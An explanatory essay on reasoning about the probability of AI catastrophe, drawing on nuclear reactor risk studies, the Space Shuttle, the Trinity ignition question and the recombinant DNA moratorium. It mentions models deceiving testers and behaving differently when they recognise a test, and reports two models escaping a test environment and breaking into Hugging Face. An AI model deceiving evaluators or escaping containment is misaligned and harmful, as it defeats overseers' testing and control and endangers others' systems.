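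According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models mostly drafted under researchers' direction, people in the same organisations who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about risk. Geoffrey Irving and Neel Nanda both have experience of Google DeepMind, but Irving puts the odds at a coin toss, while Nanda puts the probability at 10 percent or more.

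Richard Hanania, an American commentator, thinks such disagreement leaves outsiders with nothing to defer to. He points out that the middle half of the answers in the latest round of ESPAI ran from 1 to 25 percent. Most of those researchers don't work at frontier companies, so their disagreement reveals little about private evidence. The disagreement between Irving and Nanda is more informative, since it shows that whatever both men saw at work was not decisive enough to bring them to the same number.

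### Moving from 1 to 10 percent

Suppose a researcher joins a frontier company believing that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 percent, and a year later she puts it at 10 percent. Her odds have risen from 1:99 to 1:9, a factor of 11. If she changed her mind rationally, Bayes' theorem implies that what she saw at work was 11 times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not.

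No probability can exceed 1, so evidence this strong can have had at most a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9 percent, of turning up if no catastrophe is coming. That excludes anything a company would probably also see while developing safe and useful AI. The invented figures below illustrate how much different discoveries might change the estimate of someone who starts at 1 percent.

| Private observation | Chance if catastrophe is coming | Chance if it is not | Ratio | New estimate |
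|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model does weeks of research alone | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| A model deceives its testers, and retraining fails to stop it | 60% | 15% | 4 | 3.9% |
| Every known method of correcting models fails, and fails worse as they grow more capable | 55% | 5% | 11 | 10% |

The first observation is impressive but is only weak evidence of catastrophe, because AI that does research is likely in good futures too. Someone who made the first two observations, and could treat them as independent, would multiply their ratios to get 6 and arrive at an estimate of 5.7 percent. However, observations inside one company are seldom independent. If ten colleagues watched the same test, that counts as one observation.

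A less arbitrary check uses LEAP's median estimates of the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, which are 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Suppose an insider accepts both figures and is certain that progress will be slow, then learns at work that it will be rapid. That is about the largest discovery she could make about the pace of AI, yet it raises her odds of catastrophe by a factor of only 5.4. For a factor of 11, she would also have to learn something about alignment or about how people will respond.

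The table's last row describes such a discovery, but the insiders who went public in September did not report one. Hubinger cited recursive self-improvement and the lack of a plan, while calling current models a low risk. Coxon relied on what his colleagues believed. Confidentiality agreements might explain why people leave out details, but someone who had watched every method of correction fail would be unlikely to call current models a low risk. Their warnings read more like a judgment about a future system, based mostly on public arguments.

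Some disagreements are too wide for private evidence of this strength to explain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how 22 people who disagreed about the danger worked together to find the questions, answerable by 2030, that would most change their minds. The worried group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent. The worried group's odds were about 200 times as high, so moving a sceptic that far would take more than two independent discoveries as strong as the one in the last row.

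A rational person also can't expect to become much more worried. If the new researcher gave herself more than a 1 in 10 chance of ending the year with an estimate of 10 percent, her estimate today would already have to be above 1 percent. So if each year's newcomers went from 1 percent to 10 percent, later recruits should have learned to start higher, or else something besides evidence was raising their estimates.

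Someone who starts with a higher estimate needs much less evidence. ESPAI's median was 5 percent until 2023, and going from 5 to 10 percent takes a likelihood ratio of only 2.1. On the table's invented figures, one model that deceived its testers would be more than enough. How much of Hubinger's 10 percent could come from what he saw at work therefore depends largely on what he believed beforehand.

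## The missing operating record

AI insiders may give catastrophe a higher probability than earlier technology experts did because superintelligence has no operating record, the accumulated experience of a technology in use from which people can estimate failure rates. Starting beliefs matter most when there is no such record to correct them. Someone who began the 1970s with an exaggerated fear of nuclear reactors could watch them run year after year without melting down, and should have lost some of that fear.

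This explanation could hold even if insiders have seen nothing secret, but it assumes that earlier experts got their low estimates from operating experience and that experts without such experience tend to give high ones. The history of nuclear power fits poorly with both assumptions.

### How engineers calculate very small probabilities

Meltdowns are too rare to count, so nuclear engineers break them down into smaller failures that are common enough to count. Chemical engineers do the same with explosions and toxic leaks.

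An event tree starts with one fault, such as a burst pipe, and follows the consequences forward. At each safety system it splits into one branch where the system works and one where it fails. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and works backward to the broken parts and human mistakes that could have caused it. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) gives the example of two open valves side by side. Both have to close by mistake before the flow stops, so an engineer who thinks they fail independently multiplies their probabilities. If either fault alone were enough, she would add them, which is accurate when the probabilities are small.

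In the simplest route to a meltdown, a reactor loses its cooling water and then its emergency cooling fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Either of two emergency pumps can cool the core, and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the pumps fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. The core then melts by this route once in 10 million reactor-years (1,000 × 10,000).

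A few hundred trial starts would show whether a pump fails about once in 100 attempts. Nobody could check the final figure that way. It depends on the pump data and on the assumption that failures are independent, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose one pump failure in ten is what engineers call a common cause failure, in which something such as a shared power supply disables both pumps. Both pumps then fail about once in 900 attempts, and the meltdown becomes about eleven times as likely, although each pump is as reliable as before.

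### The 1975 Reactor Safety Study

In the 1950s, General Electric, which ran the government's plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, tried to calculate the probability of a disaster. A company statistician proposed the method in 1953. Within eight months the company found it couldn't produce realistic figures, according to *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016). Its staff struggled to imagine every path to failure, and its statisticians and engineers didn't know each other's fields.

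The first full calculation came two decades later, in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, estimated that a reactor core would melt once in 20,000 reactor-years. For the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by about 1980, that meant one chance in 200 each year. The team expected most meltdowns to kill nobody. It put the yearly chance that any of the 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people at one in a million, about the same as the chance of a meteor doing so. The summary gave its accident probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction, which for meltdowns is a range from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000 per reactor-year.

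Critics attacked these figures so fiercely that the commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group approved of the method but could not tell whether the meltdown estimate was too high or too low. Its members were sure that the study had "greatly understated" its uncertainty. The study's weak treatment of common cause failures might have made reactors look too safe, but it also gave operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant, which made reactors look too dangerous. The group could not weigh one error against the other. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has also criticised plant risk studies, arguing that they assume far fewer mistakes by workers than operating experience shows.

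The Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded by withdrawing any past endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Tom Wellock, the commission's historian, points out in *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) that Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as significant sources of meltdown risk. Both occurred at Three Mile Island. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that regulators were not giving those dangers enough priority. The trees had been more useful for finding weak points than for estimating how often a core would melt.

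### What a run without failures can prove

When Rasmussen's team published its estimate, American commercial reactors of the type it studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. Simple algebra shows that this record was weak evidence that meltdowns were rare.

If trials are independent and each has the same probability *p* of failure, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of no failures in *n* trials would be less than 5 percent.

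For 200 reactor-years, the bound is 3/200, or 1.5 percent a year, which is 300 times the study's estimate of one in 20,000. The record was consistent with Rasmussen's figure, but also with a meltdown every 70 reactor-years or so. His low figure came from data on components and from the trees that combined them. Nuclear experts in the 1970s therefore had no long record of avoiding meltdowns, and in that respect they were closer to today's AI researchers than the usual contrast suggests. But they could count the failures of a reactor's parts.

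The number of clean trials needed grows quickly as the claim becomes stronger:

| Claimed failure rate, at most | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

The last row is a real problem for aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a program that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. A program that just meets this standard fails on average once every ten billion hours. Observing one failure would take more than a million years with a single copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

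Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) by starting from an observer's beliefs. Someone who begins in a particular kind of complete ignorance and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000. To be confident after so short a test that it will run for a million hours, she would need to have believed that before the test.

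Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less, because programmers find the faults that cause frequent failures early and are left with the rare ones. In one command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recognises that testing can hardly ever demonstrate extreme reliability.

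### Why AI testing gives less reassurance

Trials without a catastrophe are evidence about the next trial only if the next trial is similar. Even Rasmussen's team warned readers not to multiply its meltdown figure by the 1,000 reactors that might exist in 2000, because later reactors would differ from the ones it had studied, and the team expected them to be safer.

AI companies replace their models far more often than utilities replace reactors. Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two software products are. Suppose we generously treat each new model as another trial of the same method. By their formula, a method that has succeeded *n* times in a row has a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of succeeding again, so after ten safe models, the chance that the eleventh will be unsafe is still 1 in 12. They consider even this kind of calculation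 optimistic, because the new product may differ in an important way.

A new model also usually has more ability to do harm. A reactor poses much the same danger in its eleventh year as in its first ten, so ten years of safe operation are evidence about the next. But if a chatbot was unable to break into a computer network, the fact that it never did so is almost no evidence about how a later model will behave when it can.

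Littlewood and Strigini add that test cases have to match the conditions of real use. This is hard with ordinary software, and it may be harder with a capable AI model, which, unlike a pump, might recognise a test and behave differently. If so, even a million successful tests could be evidence only of how the model behaves in tests. Retraining a model to remove a fault may also introduce a worse one, as any software fix may.

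Fault trees don't help much either. Hubinger's 10 percent can be split, as earlier, into a small event tree with two branches, the probability that somebody builds superintelligence and the probability that it then kills everyone. An engineer would want a measured rate for each branch, and nobody has one for either. Nor can anyone break a trained model down into parts with known failure rates, as engineers can with pumps and valves.

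The most basic obstacle is that an operating record can't include extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from an AI system that killed everyone. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, regulators paid new attention to small leaks and operator error.

### From ignorance to 10 percent

Because AI has no operating record, nobody can rule out a catastrophe, but it doesn't follow that the probability is substantial. It may be 10 percent, or it may be one in a million.

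In 1957, when reactors had almost no operating record, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year. It admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of the figure, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Nuclear experts arrived at this very low number despite knowing little about how reactors would perform, so ignorance alone can't explain why estimates of AI risk are often high.

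One can try to calculate a probability from ignorance alone. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if a system has run for *t* years without failing, the chance that it fails within the next ten is 10/(*t* + 10). Applied to human survival, the formula gives these answers:

| When the record starts | Years without extinction | Chance of extinction in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT | 4 | 71% |
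| First general-purpose electronic computers | about 80 | 11% |
| First modern humans | about 300,000 | 0.003% |

The middle row happens to be close to Hubinger's figure, but the formula gives no reason to prefer that row. Choosing a row requires first deciding whether AI resembles past computers, the ordinary hazards of human history or something quite new. That decision rests on an argument about AI, and it determines nearly all of the answer.

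A more sophisticated version of the argument relies on averages. Suppose a researcher thinks the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.01 percent, 1 percent or 30 percent. Her overall probability is the average, a little over 10 percent. Almost all of that comes from the highest figure, so she can honestly say "10 percent" mainly because she is unsure. This would fit Axios's suggestion that a p(doom) of 10 percent is often shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

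The same arithmetic shows why Lewis's complaint mattered. Suppose the true meltdown rate was equally likely to be a fifth of Rasmussen's estimate, equal to it or five times as high. The average would be about twice his estimate. If the factor was 100 instead of five, the average would be about 34 times his estimate, or one meltdown in 600 reactor-years, even though the middle value would be the same.

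Uncertainty can therefore raise a probability, but only if the high values get substantial weight. If the researcher gave the 30 percent figure one chance in thirty instead of one in three, and split the rest equally, her overall probability would fall to about 1.5 percent. The missing data don't determine which weight is right, so she needs some other reason to take the 30 percent figure seriously, such as the claim that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence.

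A good theory can replace an operating record. Lewis and colleagues point out that nobody needs to toss a symmetrical coin to know that heads has a probability of one half, and physicists in the 1940s used calculation, not experience, to assess whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how superintelligence would behave.

Without an operating record, we should expect experts to disagree, because people who start far apart can stay that way for decades if no evidence brings them together. The very wide spread of researchers' estimates in ESPAI fits this explanation. So do the nanotechnology researchers who worried about health before toxicologists had studied the question, though their worry was mild.

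But superforecasters have no operating record for superintelligence either, and in the XPT they thought extinction from AI was much less likely than the AI experts did. The missing record therefore can't explain why the AI experts were more worried than the superforecasters. It may help explain why AI experts' estimates are higher than those of nuclear experts, because no run of safe years has lowered the AI estimates, but it doesn't explain why those estimates were high to begin with.

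### Ranges, and refusing to give a number

Some critics conclude that nobody should state a probability. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She writes that the odds of dying in a plane crash rest on a century of aviation data, whereas AI extinction has no baseline. She quotes the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters have no special knowledge or models that make their hunches better than anyone else's.

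Shendruk is right that nobody has measured Hubinger's 10 percent, but that doesn't make the number meaningless. Rasmussen's team used subjective judgments too, and Lewis and colleagues defended the practice in principle, noting that racetrack betting odds match the results remarkably well over time. But the accuracy of those odds gives little reason to trust forecasts of extinction, because bettors see thousands of races finish and extinction forecasters get no such feedback. Shendruk also remarks that religions have wrongly predicted the end of the world for thousands of years, which is a poor argument because nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction.

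A less drastic answer is to give a range. In the theory of imprecise probabilities, a person's belief can be an interval, such as 0.1 to 30 percent. Someone with that interval would pay up to 10 cents for a ticket worth 100 dollars if the event occurs, and would sell one for 30 dollars or more. At prices in between she would do neither. The width of the interval shows how little she knows, which a single figure such as 10 percent does not. However, a wide interval often does not settle what to do. A company might reasonably continue its work if the risk is 0.1 percent, but plainly should not if it is 30 percent.

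Lewis and colleagues similarly recommended that, for parts of a reactor with too little data, engineers state the limits of their knowledge "without pressure to quantify" anything beyond an upper or lower bound. Wolfe, the OpenAI researcher, did the same when he said he didn't know his probability of literal extinction.

People can also take precautions without agreeing on a probability. In the late 1940s the physicist Edward Teller led a committee that reviewed the safety of American reactors. It had no means of calculating the chance of an accident, so it asked for an empty zone around each reactor, with a radius in miles equal to 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts. For a reactor of 250,000 kilowatts, that meant five miles. The committee said openly that it was cautious because it was ignorant. The rule soon proved unworkable, even at remote Hanford.

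Numbers make technologies easier to compare, but the comparisons can sometimes mislead. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports a remark by one of the MIT Delphi study's authors that nuclear power or aviation would treat risks above 10 percent as intolerable. Those industries set their limits for risks that engineers calculate from failure data, while the experts in the study relied on judgment.

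### When people trusted a record too much

If earlier experts were calm because they misread their records, their overconfidence, rather than excessive fear among AI insiders, might explain the difference between the two groups.

The operating record of nuclear reactors gives mixed support to Rasmussen's estimate. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and his estimate implies about one meltdown in that time. Three major accidents have melted the cores of five reactors: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. If the expected number of accidents was one, the chance of three or more was about 8 percent. The comparison is rough, because the study covered only American water-cooled reactors and Chernobyl had a very different design. Fukushima was also a common cause failure, in which one tsunami disabled several reactors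 at once.

On this count, the estimate was too low by a factor of three to five, which is a decent result for a calculation about something that had never happened. It is also close to the limit the industry gave at the time. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a reply to Lewis from the power industry's research institute, argued that the study's results were at most four times too optimistic and probably too pessimistic. The industry was wrong about the results being too pessimistic, but the record gives little support to the idea that nuclear engineers were calm only because they had fooled themselves.

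The Space Shuttle is a much clearer case of overconfidence. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Shuttle Challenger and its crew. He found that NASA staff's estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the high figures, and managers gave the very low ones.

Before Challenger's last launch, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the 3/*n* rule, this showed only that the risk was probably below 12.5 percent per flight. To support the managers' estimate, NASA would have needed 300,000 flights without a loss. By the time the programme ended in 2011, it had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, slightly worse than the engineers' estimate.

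Feynman's engineers are an important precedent because they were insiders who worked on the technology every day, rated its danger up to a thousand times higher than their managers did, and were right. Hubinger's defenders could reasonably cite them, but the engineers were judging rockets that had flown and whose engines they had tested.

On earlier Shuttle flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets without destroying them. NASA managers took the safe landings as a sign that the seals had a margin of safety. Feynman compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort before the next. The seal damage was a precursor event, a failure that stops short of disaster but provides evidence of how likely disaster is.

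### An AI break-in as a precursor event

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a confined environment during testing, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called it the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally". The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* reports that a model had escaped its developers' control before, but that many people found this incident especially concerning.

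A reactor analyst would place such an event on an event tree and ask what else would have had to fail before the core melted. The break-in is evidence about an early branch of a similar tree for AI. AI systems can leave a test environment and act on real computers without permission, which was only a prediction a few years ago. Anyone who was sure that test environments would contain AI systems should now be less sure.

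The break-in leaves the later branches almost as uncertain as before. It does not show whether a future system would try to keep control of what it had reached, or whether people would fail to stop it. Outsiders can't even calculate a rate for the early branch without knowing how many comparable tests ended without an escape. If companies published the number of such tests along with the failures, AI would begin to have an operating record for this one kind of accident.

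How much the incident should raise someone's p(doom) depends on how likely it was if things are going to turn out well. Careless security and capable models could easily lead to a break-in even then, so the incident should raise most people's estimates only slightly.

The day Altman's interview came out, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to pace the automation of AI development. The passage The Straits Times quotes from it is about AI research accelerating beyond human control and doesn't mention Hugging Face. The break-in may have made some people more willing to sign. But it can't be the source of the fear, because the median AI researcher already gave an extremely bad outcome a 5 percent chance in 2016, ten years earlier.

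## Scientists who feared their own work before it had a record

Like AI researchers today, some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb and some of the biologists who first spliced genes warned about their own work before it had an operating record. The Oregon psychologists, by contrast, surveyed their risk experts in the late 1970s, when commercial nuclear power was about twenty years old. Perhaps builders usually fear a technology at first and calm down later, and AI insiders look unusual only because researchers surveyed earlier experts when their technologies were older.

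### Teller's question

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a few theorists at Berkeley to discuss whether a fission bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, would work. Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski were among them. According to the traditional account, given in *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), they quickly agreed that it would and spent the rest of the meeting on the hydrogen bomb, which gets its energy from fusing light nuclei. They hoped to start the fusion with the heat of a fission bomb.

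Teller asked whether the same heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to cause more, the reaction might burn through the whole atmosphere. He relied on his own calculations, which reportedly suggested that a fission bomb might be hot enough. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and Bethe later said that some of Teller's assumptions were unjustified, according to Nautilus.

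In a 1991 interview with John Horgan, published as *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that the question caused "great excitement". Oppenheimer took it to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely" and, by his account, soon convinced the other two. According to Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024), Compton later wrote that he and Oppenheimer had decided they needed more experiments to be sure.

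Teller suffered no penalty for raising the alarm. Bethe thought the idea was nonsense, but he commended Teller for putting Konopinski, who was very good at calculations, on the problem.

### Energy gained and energy lost

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the physics in a classified Los Alamos report, LA-602, in August 1946. The first atomic test, Trinity, had taken place a year before, so the decision to go ahead with it must have relied on earlier calculations.

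A nuclear fire can spread only if newly heated air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. The report therefore compares two rates at each temperature. The gain per nucleus is proportional to

*N* × ⟨*σv*⟩ × *Q*,

where *N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a given volume, *v* is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, *σ* is the effective size of the target one presents to the other, and *Q* is the energy each fusion releases. The angle brackets mean an average over all the speeds in the hot air.

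Because nobody knew *σ*, the three physicists adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers". They assumed that nuclei with enough energy to overcome their electrical repulsion would react whenever they touched, and that each reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), about the most that a likely reaction could supply.

The air loses energy mainly through its electrons. Fast nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which give off X-rays when they swerve past nuclei. Cold air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy away.

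The report calls the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. A fire can't spread while this ratio stays above 1. The ratio falls as the air gets hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 at roughly 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. The report calls this decline disquieting, but the 1.6 already includes the exaggerated assumptions, and no bomb could make the air that hot. Bethe (1946) estimated that an atomic bomb heats the surrounding air to about a million degrees.

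A bomb would also have to heat a large enough volume of air. In a small volume, the fast particles from each fusion would escape into cold air before they could heat other nitrogen nuclei. The report puts the necessary radius at 57 metres. By its figures, heating that much air to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, even if all the energy went into the air. The report estimates that at most 1 percent would. The Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram, so it fell short by a factor of more than 100 million.

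In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure these reactions. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion turned out to be less likely than LA-602 had assumed. Alexander Zucker, one of the experimenters, said that for security reasons nobody had told him directly why anyone wanted the data.

Bethe had meanwhile published an independent argument, based on the stars, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* for March 1946. Stars contain the same elements as air and water, at about 20 million degrees, and even at that temperature hydrogen takes millions of years to use up the carbon. That is at least 10¹⁴ times too slow for an explosion. Stars can sustain such slow reactions because their radiation takes so long to escape, whereas a small bubble of hot water would cool almost at once. Bethe acknowledged that astronomers' estimates of temperatures inside stars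 were partly theoretical, so he treated the stars only as supporting evidence.

### How sure they were

LA-602 ends less certainly than its calculations might suggest. It mentions a distant possibility that the atmosphere could burn in some more complicated way, and calls for further work because its argument is complex and has little experimental support.

Bethe's statements became firmer with time. He told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", as Time reported, and in the 1970s he wrote that there was "no chance whatever" of it. By then, the Oak Ridge measurements and much larger bomb tests had given him good reason to be more confident. But he also told Horgan that he had been completely certain at Trinity that ignition would not happen, and that his only worry was that the device that starts the chain reaction would fail. He may have forgotten some earlier doubt,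 or he may have been careful in front of the senators.

Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who studied matter under high pressure, was more worried than the nuclear physicists. Before the underwater bomb tests planned for 1946, he wrote to Bethe that even the best human intellect lacks the imagination to foresee what happens far into new territory. He admitted he was an outsider to nuclear physics. He also feared the public would turn against science if it learned that physicists had taken such a risk on a weak argument.

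Bridgman's objection applies to any calculation of a tiny risk, because the calculation may be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes the point with a simple formula. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the safety argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

An argument that ignition is impossible rules it out only if the argument is sound, and the argument may be flawed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is, ignition has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The overall risk is then one in a million.

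Los Alamos made a serious error of this kind in its 1954 hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked how much energy one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a study of lawsuits over a particle collider, asks whether the collider's safety arguments might contain a similar mistake.

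But the Castle Bravo prediction was wrong by a factor of about two to four. The heat Trinity could supply was too small for ignition by a factor of more than 100 million, and Bethe's argument from the stars would also have had to be wrong. The ignition calculation had a large margin and a second line of argument to support it, which are the best protection against a mistake nobody has noticed.

### Compton's "three in a million"

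The idea that the Manhattan Project knowingly risked destroying the Earth comes mostly from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. She reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of this had been more than about three in a million, and that calculations put the chance slightly lower. The addendum to Horgan's interview gives Buck's figure as one in three million, which is a ninth as large.

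In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced Compton's figure. LA-602 contains no probability and no basis for deriving one. Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

It is harder to decide whether Compton said it at all. Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Writing in Nautilus, Philip Ball points out that many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place. Kent infers that Compton probably did say it because, as far as Kent knows, he never corrected an article that made him look reckless. His silence is weak evidence, though, especially since the article caused little controversy at the time. Compton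 may well have named a limit he would have accepted, but almost certainly nobody calculated the actual risk and found it just below that limit.

Three in a million is high, even as a limit. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, it amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. Kent argues that to be consistent with ordinary radiation safety policy, the risk of global catastrophe would have to be no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

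Later physicists also misjudged what their numbers meant. When Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start a new collider, Dar and colleagues calculated that ten years of operation had less than a 2 in 100 million chance of destroying the Earth. They concluded that the machine could safely run for 500 million years. But that is 50 million ten-year runs, and at the upper limit of their estimate, the total chance of destruction would be about 63 percent. The scientists were experts in physics but not in risk analysis, and much the same is true of an AI engineer who gives a p(doom).

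### The biologists' moratorium

Around 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into the bacterium *E. coli*, some strains of which live in the human gut. He put off the experiment after colleagues objected. In the summer of 1973 about 140 leading molecular biologists met in New Hampshire and heard about a much easier way to join DNA from different species, a technique known as recombinant DNA. "Here was someone talking about putting any two kinds of DNA together," recalled Maxine Singer, who co-chaired the meeting, in Time's *Doomsday*.

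The biologists voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences, and Singer and her co-chair, Dieter Söll, wrote the letter. In their draft, they called some of the hybrid molecules "potentially hazardous". One colleague who read it objected that nobody could know whether they were, and that nothing so far indicated a hazard. In the version published in *Science*, Singer and Söll wrote more cautiously that some hybrids might prove hazardous, and acknowledged that nobody had established a hazard.

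The academy asked Berg to lead a committee. Its members included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the technique, according to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*. In July 1974 the committee published an open letter, usually known as the Berg letter, asking scientists everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and on inserting DNA from tumour viruses and other animal viruses.

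The committee worried that a dangerous gene might spread from a laboratory into people or animals, because *E. coli* can exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. In its letter, the committee acknowledged that it was judging potential rather than demonstrated risks. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, which was the first in the history of science, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

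The signatories were asking to delay their own field's most promising experiments, so self-interest is a poor explanation for their warning. They also attracted political attention they had not wanted. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA work for several months, and members of Congress proposed laws to regulate the research.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, along with lawyers and journalists, to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. The organisers' summary, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), recommended that most of the work go ahead with precautions matched to the estimated risk. These included physical barriers, such as sealed laboratories, and biological ones, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. In June 1976 the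 National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of the research, turned these ideas into guidelines. It relaxed them substantially from 1979, and within a few years most experiments were exempt.

### Was the alarm excessive?

James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 Berg letter and soon publicly regretted it. The letter's critics have a good case, since nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA experiments. The usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, had spent decades in culture and was poorly suited to life in the gut. Specialists in infectious disease who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that inserting foreign DNA into K-12 was very unlikely to turn it into an epidemic germ. Much of what they relied on was known in 1974, so the molecular biologists might have worried less if they had consulted such specialists earlier.

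But some of the reassuring evidence exists because people were alarmed. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice, in a laboratory with the strictest containment. The bacteria didn't infect the mice. The experiment directly tested one of the dangers the Berg letter had named, and probably nobody would have done it otherwise. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had supported strict controls, set out to breed a weakened strain for safe use. By 1977 he had learned enough about how poorly K-12 survives to write to the head of the NIH that he no longer considered such work a danger to people.

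The safe record of the contained laboratories shows much less than the mouse experiments, which could distinguish harmless bacteria from dangerous ones. Harmless bacteria would certainly cause no outbreak. Dangerous bacteria would also have a 95 percent chance of causing none if containment worked 95 percent of the time. A record without outbreaks was therefore only about 1.05 times as likely with harmless bacteria as with dangerous ones in good laboratories, so years of safe work under strict rules could hardly show which kind they were.

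The biologists overestimated the danger of K-12, but their caution was reasonable. The general moratorium lasted about seven months, and the people who proposed it looked for evidence that could prove them wrong.

### Fear of what governments would do

Some atomic scientists feared their bomb because they expected it to work. In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, warned the government against a surprise atomic attack on Japan. They argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly, because foreign scientists knew the basic physics and could work out the remaining steps. They also argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control and start an arms race. They suggested demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island.

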